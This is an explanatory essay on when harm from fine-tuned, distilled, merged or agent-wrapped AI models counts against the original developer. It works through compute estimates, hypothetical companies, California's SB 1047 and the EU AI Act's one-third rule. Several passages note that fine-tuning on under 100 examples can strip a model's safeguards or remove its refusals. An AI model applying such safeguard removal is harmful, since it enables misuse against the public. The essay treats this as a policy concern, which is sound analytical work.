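# When harm from a fine-tuned AI model, or from software built on a model, counts against the original developer

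## How models are modified and combined, and what it means for harm to count against a developer

Few organisations train a large AI model from scratch. Most adapt a model that another company has trained, called the base model. They train it further on their own data, use its outputs to train a smaller model, or build it into software that can search files and run programs. If the result then helps someone write malware, or gives a patient dangerous advice, the company that trained the base model (the original developer) and the company that adapted it both contributed to the harm. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have divided responsibility between the two companies in different ways, and a lawsuit over a companion chatbot has raised the question in an American court.

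People adapt models on a very large scale. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry. An earlier survey that the paper cites found that more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent.

### Changing the weights, and changing what surrounds them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI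 Safety Report 2026*. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on those servers, so customers can modify some closed models too.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than it first learned from. A hospital might use radiology reports, while someone with bad intentions might use examples of the model complying with requests it would normally refuse. Many people who modify models train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and keep the original weights frozen. Most text- and image-generating models on Hugging Face rely on adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). The adapter file may be tiny, but it is run together with the original model, so in practice the weights have changed. Continued training is the same operation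 with much more data, perhaps enough to teach the model a new language or a whole technical field. There is no natural boundary between fine-tuning and continued training, which helps explain why lawmakers have used numerical cut-offs.

Merging also changes weights, but without any training. Someone averages the weights of two or more models of the same design, which needs almost no computing power. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of model lineages, lists 143 models in the family around Alibaba's base model Qwen-2.5-7B. Some have one parent model, and others were merged from several.

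In distillation, a "teacher" model writes answers and a "student" model trains on them. The student picks up the teacher's behaviour from this text, without copying its weights. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation also works on closed models, since the student needs only outputs. Definitions of a derivative model can miss distillation. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, annotators counted a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights, which excludes a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers.

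Other adaptations don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is an instruction that an operator places before every conversation. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and pastes relevant passages into the model's input. Agent software, also called scaffolding, runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool such as a web browser, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. These methods use computing power whenever the product runs, but they involve no training. People usually distinguish a model from a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

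Changes that leave a model's weights alone can still have large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites measurements of inexpensive improvements such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Some of the techniques involved a little fine-tuning, so the figures don't measure the effect of software changes alone. Retraining can also achieve things that software changes can't. *SIA* (2026) describes an AI system that revises both its agent software and its weights. Updating the weights led the model to designs for graphics-chip code that it had never produced under any version of the software. A legal test based only on changes to the weights, or only on the computing power spent on training, will therefore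 miss some changes that matter.

### Estimating training compute

Several laws nonetheless sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the 6. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then requires a backward pass, to work out how each weight should move, and that costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. For a model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text,

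6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is a rough figure. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a more detailed count for Meta's Llama 2 models comes out 12 to 20% higher than the formula's result. The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models P should count only the parameters used. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, takes more computation per token because the model has to generate the answers first. It takes about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, using the counting method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Errors of this size hardly matter when two training runs differ a millionfold, but they could matter a great deal to a company just under a legal threshold.

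Deciding what to include can change the total more than any of this. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. It counts the compute used to produce every set of weights that went into a merged model. It also counts the compute spent generating training text that isn't public, including samples the developer discarded. But it lets a developer leave out the compute that trained the teacher in a distillation, so a distilled model's total starts close to zero however much the model learned from its teacher.

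### Five imaginary companies

Suppose company A trains the trillion-parameter model in the calculation above and publishes the weights. Four other companies build on it without any dealings with A.

| Company | What it does | A's weights | Training compute | Approximate chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the base model on 5 × 10¹³ tokens | Original | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million |
| B | Fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens | Altered | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $100 |
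| C | Continues training it | Altered | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $67 million |
| D | Builds an agent on it | Unaltered | None | None |
| E | Distils a small model from its outputs | Not copied | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | $340,000 |

The rental costs assume Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which are the figures in one of the Commission's worked examples, and a price of $3 per chip-hour. B's job takes about 34 chip-hours. (B would have to spread them over dozens of chips at once, because a trillion weights don't fit in the memory of one.)

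B's 10 million tokens are about as much text as a hundred novels, and B uses one five-millionth of A's compute. That may still be more than enough to remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has undone techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). C's budget would cover almost 7 trillion tokens, and its compute is a little over an eighth of A's. E could reach its total by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens of public text and then on 4 billion tokens written by A's model. Almost all of the compute would go to the public text, even if the abilities that customers pay for came mostly from A's model.

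D has close counterparts in business. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose agents help banks and insurers with investment research and due diligence. The company uses OpenAI's models with chained prompts and document retrieval, without retraining them.

### Assessing, reporting and paying

If one of these products does harm, the harm can "count against" A in three senses. It may be among the risks that A had to assess before releasing the model, it may be an incident that A has to report to a public authority, or A may have to pay for it. AI safety statutes usually deal with assessment and reporting, while the duty to pay mostly comes from product liability and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, warn that companies often overlook this distinction,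 and that liability for a modified model can differ considerably from the regulatory duties attached to it.

Duties to assess risk apply before any harm occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Where a law adopts that standard, A has to consider what someone with B's budget could turn A's model into. Regulators could penalise A for skipping the assessment even if nobody ever attempts such fine-tuning and there is no incident to report or victim to compensate.

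Suppose a thief copies A's weights a week before their release and does nothing with them. The EU AI Act imposes a reporting duty on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission reads that duty as covering serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. A would have to report the theft, but would again have nobody to compensate.

An accident with D's agent could have the opposite result. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers because it retrieves an outdated manual. Suppose D's agent does this and a worker loses a hand. That injury is far below the scale of catastrophe that laws on the most advanced models require developers to assess. It's also not clear that A would have to report it. The Commission's reading covers model malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, but A's model arguably didn't malfunction,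 since it accurately passed on what the old manual contained. The worker can still sue, and a court would then have to decide whether D must pay alone or A, as supplier of a component, owes something too.

### Capability on one side, control on the other

The case for holding A responsible starts with the spending shown in the table. A spent half a billion dollars giving the model its abilities, and B spent a hundred dollars redirecting them. Hacker and Holweg also argue that A is what economists call the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, because it costs less for one developer to act at the source than for a thousand companies to act downstream. Before release, A can keep the weights closed or filter dangerous material out of the training data. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a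 model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added later did.

Once the weights are public, though, A may never learn that B exists. Hacker and Holweg think it makes little sense to give an original developer duties about a particular fine-tuning run, because it often won't know about the run. Williams and colleagues add that no original developer is likely to predict, let alone prevent, every risky modification. If A were held responsible for all of them, it might stop publishing weights, or restrict harmless modifications along with dangerous ones.

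B seems like the natural party to test the modified model because it chose the training data and decided to release the result, but it may not know how A trained the original or which safeguards the fine-tuning has weakened. A company that spent $100 on a modification is also unlikely to hire biosecurity experts to examine it. Even businesses that change a model much less have trouble getting information about it. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 and struggled to make sure OpenAI would deliver the documentation the company thought it needed.

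The way A releases the model determines what A and B can each see and control. If B fine-tunes a closed model on A's servers, A can inspect the training data and refuse the job, but B can't look inside the model it is changing. If B downloads open weights instead, B can examine everything it downloaded, but A can't see any of B's fine-tuning. A single rule for both arrangements will probably fit one of them poorly.

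Hacker and Holweg propose a practical way to separate the two contributions, which is to keep a copy of the base model and give it the input that led to the harm. If the base model behaves properly under standard test conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. This works well enough when B's data introduced a false fact, but less well when B removed a refusal. The base model would refuse to help with a weapon and so pass the test, even though the knowledge B exposed came from A's training. The test shows who changed the behaviour, but not how much A should answer for supplying a dangerous ability behind a safeguard that cost $100 to remove.

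In March 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. They noted that news coverage tends to focus on the misuse of a product and seldom establishes whether anyone had modified the model inside it.

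## California's SB 1047: fine-tuned copies and the compute cutoff

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. It never became law, but in the six months after its introduction legislators wrote four different rules for deciding when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. Under the versions written before the middle of June, company A would have been responsible for company C's model, which had 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of continued training, while later versions would have made C responsible for it.

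SB 1047 dealt only with "critical harms". The final text defined these as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. A worker who lost a hand because of D's maintenance agent would have had to rely on other law. Coverage also began only at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on the bill.

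### From no limit to a fixed line

Wiener's original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "derivative model" for any copy of a model, modified or not, and for any combination of a model with other software. The term excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. Most of the bill's duties applied to developers of large models that were not derivatives, so A had duties and B, C and D had almost none. A could not train its model if there was an unreasonable risk that somebody could use a derivative of it to cause a critical harm.

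This rule set no upper limit on further training. If a rival had downloaded A's weights and trained them with ten times the compute that A used, the result would still have counted as a derivative of A's model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* lists derivative models among the bill's sticking points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered the lack of a limit its biggest flaw. He argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, on his blog thezvi, that anyone who released open weights might have been fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

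The California Legislature responded with a proportional cutoff. Under the 5 June version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz thought this was about right because, below that level, the original developer has done most of the work and should bear the consequences. The EU later chose a proportion too, of one third. For A's model, 25% comes to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. C used a little over half of that, so its model would have remained a derivative and A's responsibility.

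Someone fine-tuning a model can apply a percentage cutoff only if they know how much compute was used to train the original. The June text therefore required developers who let others fine-tune a model to give those people enough information to tell whether they had crossed the cutoff. Mowshowitz paraphrased this as telling people the original compute "so we can divide by four".

The 25% rule lasted about two weeks. On 18 June the privacy committee proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, and the bill as amended on 20 June adopted it. The committee worried that a developer could copy its own model onto other servers and claim an exemption for the copy, because derivatives were exempt from most duties and the definition didn't require that someone else own or run them. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both their large models and the derivatives. They also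 made explicit that anyone who fine-tuned such a model beyond the compute threshold had created a new model and become its developer.

The committee's analysis gives no reason for preferring a fixed number to a percentage. With a fixed number, modifiers no longer had to know A's total, and the duty to disclose it disappeared. The cutoff also became a different share of each model's compute. It was 30% for a model that barely qualified for coverage but only 10% for A's, which is why C's run now crossed it.

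The committee also had doubts about its own cutoff. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, and OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one fine-tuning token for every 65 million original training tokens, whereas the proposed cutoff left the original developer responsible for changes using up to nearly a third of the original compute. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety over that range: "It is not clear that this is possible." Its solution was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute thresholds from 2027.

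One objection to that remedy was that an agency that could revise the cutoff could also lower it until small modifiers became regulated developers. When the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the bill in July, compute was still the only test for a fine-tuned copy. Amendments in August added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the dollar figure was meant to protect open-source work and that no agency could change it.

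Calvin described a further fix for people who download a model without knowing how much fine-tuning it has already had. Only compute that a person used themselves would count towards the cutoff. Companies might have tried to stay below the cutoff by splitting one large run among themselves, but he expected ordinary common-law principles to prevent that.

| Version of the bill | When a modifier's model stopped being A's | Who would have answered for C's model |
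|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Never, if it started from A's weights | A |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute | A |
| 20 June | At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | C |
| August | At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the cost also exceeded $10 million | C |

### The final definitions

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, defined two kinds of "covered model." The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could revise the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

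A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (with a puzzling condition about cost);
- a copy combined with other software.

SB 1047 defined a "developer" as anyone who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned a covered model or a derivative using more than the compute and cost thresholds set in the definition of a covered model. Anyone else who modified a model had none of a developer's duties.

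A would easily have qualified as the developer of a covered model, with a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that cost about $500 million. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which includes continued training. C's run, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $67 million, meets both the compute and cost thresholds for fine-tuning, so C would also have become the developer of a new covered model and had to produce its own safety protocol, audits and reports.

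Under SB 1047, D's agent was a derivative of A's model because it combined an unaltered copy of that model with other software, although the bill excluded harms to which the model had made no material contribution. A was also meant to remain responsible for B's $100 fine-tune. According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* on thezvi, the original developer remains responsible for any fine-tune that costs less than $10 million or falls below the compute threshold.

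The bill did not cover E's model. E trained it on the outputs of A's model and did not copy the model itself, so it fit none of the four descriptions of a derivative. Its 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute was also only 1/500 of the cutoff for a covered model. If E's model had caused a disaster, the state might have argued that A's model "materially enabled" the disaster, but A would have had no derivative to assess beforehand.

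Merging two models by averaging their weights exposes neither to new data, so it wouldn't have counted as fine-tuning under the bill's definition. If the merged model still counted as a copy, it would have remained a derivative however much it differed from its parents, and if both were covered models, two developers might have been responsible for it.

### What A owed for other people's versions

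Before training, A would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how A would test whether the model, or derivatives of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how those tests accounted for later modifications. The bill defined modification broadly to include fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. A would therefore have had to plan for somebody like B before training the model.

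Before release, A would have had to assess what its model could do and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm by the model and its derivatives. A could not have released the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that either would cause such harm or materially enable it. The August amendments replaced the "reasonable assurance" required by earlier drafts with "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. To decide whether A had met the standard, a court would have looked at the quality of A's protocol, whether A had followed it, what comparable developers did, and how rigorously A had investigated the risks.

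Section 22603(b)(4) also required A to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of its model and the model's derivatives, and any critical harms that resulted, could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them". An earlier version required attribution to the model "and any user responsible". In June the privacy committee added derivatives and removed the reference to users, so A no longer had to help identify the person who ran the model.

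The rest of the bill depended on the attribution duty, because a court can't decide whether a developer's model materially enabled an attack until somebody has shown that the attackers used that model. If the original developer keeps the weights on its own servers, its logs may be enough to show this. If someone else has downloaded and fine-tuned the weights, the developer has no such logs, and the evidence would have to come from something in the weights or outputs that survives fine-tuning. The bill prescribed no method. Mowshowitz thought that was fine, because the duty required only what a reasonable person would do, not perfect attribution. But the bill qualified the duty with reasonableness twice in one sentence, so a developer of open weights might have satisfied it by doing very little.

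Some other duties would have covered only what A controlled. A would have had to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but only if it affected A's own model or a derivative A controlled. The duty to be able to shut down copies would also have applied only to those under A's control. The versions made by B and D would therefore have counted against A when it assessed risks, but A would have had no general duty to report what those versions did.

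The attorney general could sue A if A's violation of these rules caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation (about $50 million for A) and 30% for later ones (about $150 million), plus damages. Because the penalty was for A's violation, A would have owed nothing under SB 1047 if it had taken reasonable care and B's version had killed people anyway. Victims could still have sued under existing law.

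The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the act to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. If A's licence had said that B accepted all responsibility for B's version, that clause would have had no effect on A's liability under the act.

### The $10 million condition

Since a modifier had to pass both tests to become a developer, the harder test decided the matter. If *p* is the price of one FLOP in dollars, responsibility moved to the modifier at

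F = max(3 × 10²⁵, 10,000,000 / *p*) FLOP.

In 2024, reaching the compute cutoff of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost more than $10 million. Mowshowitz relays a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips. At those prices, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost between $21 million and $33 million. At the rental prices assumed for companies A to E, the figure is about $50 million. On any of these estimates, a company that reached the compute cutoff had already spent at least twice the $10 million, so the August condition would have made no difference that year.

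The dollar test was a safeguard against later changes to the compute threshold. Once the price of 10²⁶ FLOP fell below about $33 million, the dollar test would be harder to meet than the compute test, and no agency could then turn more modifiers into developers by lowering the compute threshold. Mowshowitz presumed the price would fall that far by January 2027. The dollar test would also have increased the original developer's responsibility as chips got cheaper. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $10 million, a modifier could use a third of the model's original training compute and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

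The added condition also appears to have introduced a drafting mistake. In the enrolled text, the definition of a fine-tuned derivative covers a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes any copy that cost $10 million or less to fine-tune, including B's, which cost $100. B's model also falls outside the categories for unmodified copies and for copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". On that reading, A had duties concerning a $15 million fine-tune but none, under this definition, concerning a $100 one that removed every safeguard.

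A modifier takes over responsibility from A only if a run is both large and expensive, so A should remain responsible for every run that is small *or* cheap. The problem arose because the drafters instead put the same phrase, "exceeds ten million dollars", in both definitions.

| Fine-tuning run | Who answers, as apparently intended | Who answers, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up to $10 million (B) | A | Nobody |
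| Below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over $10 million | A | A |
| Above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up to $10 million | A | Nobody |
| Above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over $10 million (C) | The modifier | The modifier |

This is a reading of the text that no court ever tested. The California Legislature's comparison of versions of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows the same words in the amended bill of 22 August, so they weren't a slip made while preparing the final copy. Readers at the time interpreted the passage differently. Mowshowitz gave the intended version. A summary on the legal blog Inside Global Tech treated both the dollar figure and the compute figure as minimums for fine-tuned derivatives. The literal wording does make the dollar figure a minimum, but the words "not exceeding" rule out that reading of the compute figure.

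A court would probably have tried to repair the definition. The June version had no cost condition and plainly included B. Calvin explained the August change as protection for people who fine-tune models, and nothing in his explanation suggests that it was also meant to release the original developer. Section 7 called for the bill to be construed liberally to give effect to its purposes. A court might also have avoided the problem by treating B's model as a copy "combined with other software" as soon as B put it in an app.

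Even on the literal reading, A would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications, including B's, however little they cost. The bill expressly defined modification to include removing safeguards. But A would have escaped the duties that the bill framed in terms of derivatives, which were to build safeguards against harm by B's version and to make that harm traceable.

### The dispute over open weights

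Opponents objected most strongly to holding the original developer responsible for changes it couldn't control. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, in letters that the privacy committee quoted. It wrote that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control", and that this would make it harder for them to release models openly. The Chamber wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable, because a developer could not foresee or block every use of a model. Meta, whose Llama models were among the best-known open-weight models, also opposed the bill, according to Mowshowitz.

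Another trade association, the Chamber of Progress, had nearly the opposite complaint. It told the committee that the bill gave "special treatment" to the biggest companies' models and to anything built on them. The drafts that exempted derivatives from most duties gave startups a reason to build on one of those companies' models instead of training a rival, and the association feared that this would entrench the incumbents.

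The shutdown rule caused some of the alarm. The Chamber of Commerce had read early versions as requiring developers to build an off switch into models they gave away. The committee amended the rule to cover only derivatives that the developer controlled, and in its analysis it assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Mowshowitz pointed out that this exempted open models from a safety requirement that closed models had to meet, and he doubted that the exemption made anyone safer.

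The sponsors answered the main objection by saying that the bill required A to take care but did not require it to guarantee that its model would cause no harm. Calvin wrote that the bill moved to a reasonable care standard because "not all potential harms could be foreseen". He also argued that if a bad actor made A's safe model dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and got no help from A's model, ordinary tort law would not treat A as having caused or materially enabled the harm. The August amendments added this principle to the bill by excluding harms unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled them.

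Calvin's reply refutes the claim that A would automatically be liable for whatever B did, but his example offers little reassurance to the developer of a leading model. Hardly anyone can build a model like A's from scratch, since that costs half a billion dollars. If B's version helps with a weapon in a way that search engines and textbooks don't, A's model has almost certainly made a material difference. A also could not have defended itself by showing that another company's model would have given the same answer. The bill excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from other sources, but covered models and their derivatives did not count as other sources.

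The Chamber's argument about foresight was weak for a different reason. It was entirely foreseeable in 2024 that cheap fine-tuning would remove safeguards, even if nobody could foresee every use of a model. The privacy committee's analysis had described how few examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. But A had no way to stop the removal after release. An open-weight developer therefore had to take reasonable care almost entirely before publishing the weights, and in the last resort that could mean keeping them private.

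Mowshowitz openly accepted this outcome. He thought a developer should not release a model's weights if it finds that the model would create a risk of catastrophe that people couldn't otherwise bring about, and that no reasonable precaution would fix this. He noted that existing negligence law already supported the same conclusion. In his view, the bill would burden open models more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous. Someone who believes that the benefits of open release outweigh that risk would still reject the bill even if they understood it correctly, so the August amendments could correct misunderstandings about liability but couldn't settle this disagreement.

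The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and he vetoed it later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom then convened a working group on the most advanced models, that the group published its final report in June 2025, and that Wiener incorporated its recommendations into a much narrower bill, SB 53.

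## The EU's one-third rule for modified general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act was adopted in June 2024, while California was still amending SB 1047, and came into force that August. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Company A, whose model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has all of these duties.

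The legislators addressed people who modify someone else's model only briefly, in two recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law but create no duties by themselves. Recital 97 mentions that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", so the provider could, for example, add a description of the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital indicates how large a modification has to be to trigger these duties.

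It's unclear whose duties recital 109 limits. Hacker and Holweg point out that it could refer to A when A updates its own model, or to anyone who fine-tunes A's model. They prefer the second reading, and give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on posts from 4chan and produces a hate-speech bot. If only original providers could have duties, nobody would have to evaluate the bot, because the organisation isn't the original provider and the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning.

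The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) also take the second reading. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on them.

### A third of the original compute

Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, the European Commission uses compute. If *M* is the compute used for the modification and *C₀* the compute used to train the original, the modifier becomes a provider when

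M > C₀ / 3.

The threshold for A's model is 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $170 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. C used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13% of A's total, so C is not a provider, although the same run would have made it a developer under SB 1047. B's $100 fine-tune is far below the threshold.

The Commission chose a proportion because the compute needed for a given modification depends on the size of the model. With the estimate C ≈ 6 × P × D, training on *d* new tokens takes 6 × P × d operations, and the number of parameters cancels out:

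M / C₀ = (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D.

The rule therefore depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer did. A's model was trained on 50 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need almost 17 trillion new ones to cross the threshold. The Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally, and in particular not to discourage people from modifying small ones.

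A company can train a model further before the rule applies if the original developer trained it on more data. An annex to the guidelines describes two language models of similar size, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the other with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A company that trained the first on another 7 trillion tokens would use 39% of the original compute and become a provider. The same additional training on the second would use 19%, and the company would have no provider duties.

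The Commission expects a modification that reaches the one-third threshold to change a model's properties enough to matter to authorities and to companies building on it, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change will affect the risk. These are reasons to have a threshold, but the Commission cites no measurements to support setting it at one third. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

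The rule covers only modifiers who are distinct from the original provider and aren't acting on its behalf. It's harder to tell who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers, because the customer chooses the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting model. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the one-third rule doesn't apply. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer would have to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date for the customer's version too.

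### When the original compute is unknown

A may never have published its training compute, so the Commission set two fallback thresholds for modifiers who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

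This reverses C's position. C's training run is twelve times the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models, so C would become a provider with systemic-risk duties, even though the training run and the model are the same.

C would have good reason to estimate A's training compute. Since A published the weights, C can count the parameters and needs only a figure for the amount of training text. C stays below the one-third threshold as long as A used at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times as much as C did. For a trillion-parameter model, that corresponds to 20 trillion tokens. If A's engineers had said at a conference that they trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, C could probably rely on that.

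A doesn't appear to have any duty to give C the compute figure. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, the documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers computational resources. The FAQ's list for the separate documentation given to companies building on the model includes intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but not compute. California's draft of June 2024 would have closed this gap. Under the EU guidelines, companies that modify a model are more likely to become providers themselves if the original developer doesn't disclose the figure.

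### What a new provider owes

Suppose C had trained for longer and passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Following recital 109, its ordinary duties would cover only its changes. C would document its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary would cover only the data it had added. If C were based outside the EU, it would also need a representative there.

The systemic-risk duties are much heavier. Because A's model is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission would presume that C's version is one too. C would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. In the notification, C could argue that its version lacked the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the Commission doesn't accept added safeguards as grounds for removing the classification.

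The guidelines don't specify whether C would have to assess the whole model or only its own modification. An earlier draft, published in April 2025 as the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, explicitly required a new systemic-risk assessment of the whole modified model. The Commission left that passage out of the July guidelines. Its FAQ describes the duties after a significant modification only as documenting the changes and the new data, and doesn't mention systemic risk separately. A full assessment is still the more sensible reading, because the July guidelines apply recital 109's limit only to ordinary duties, and nobody could test a model for dangerous capabilities by examining only C's contribution.

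### The April draft and chains of small modifications

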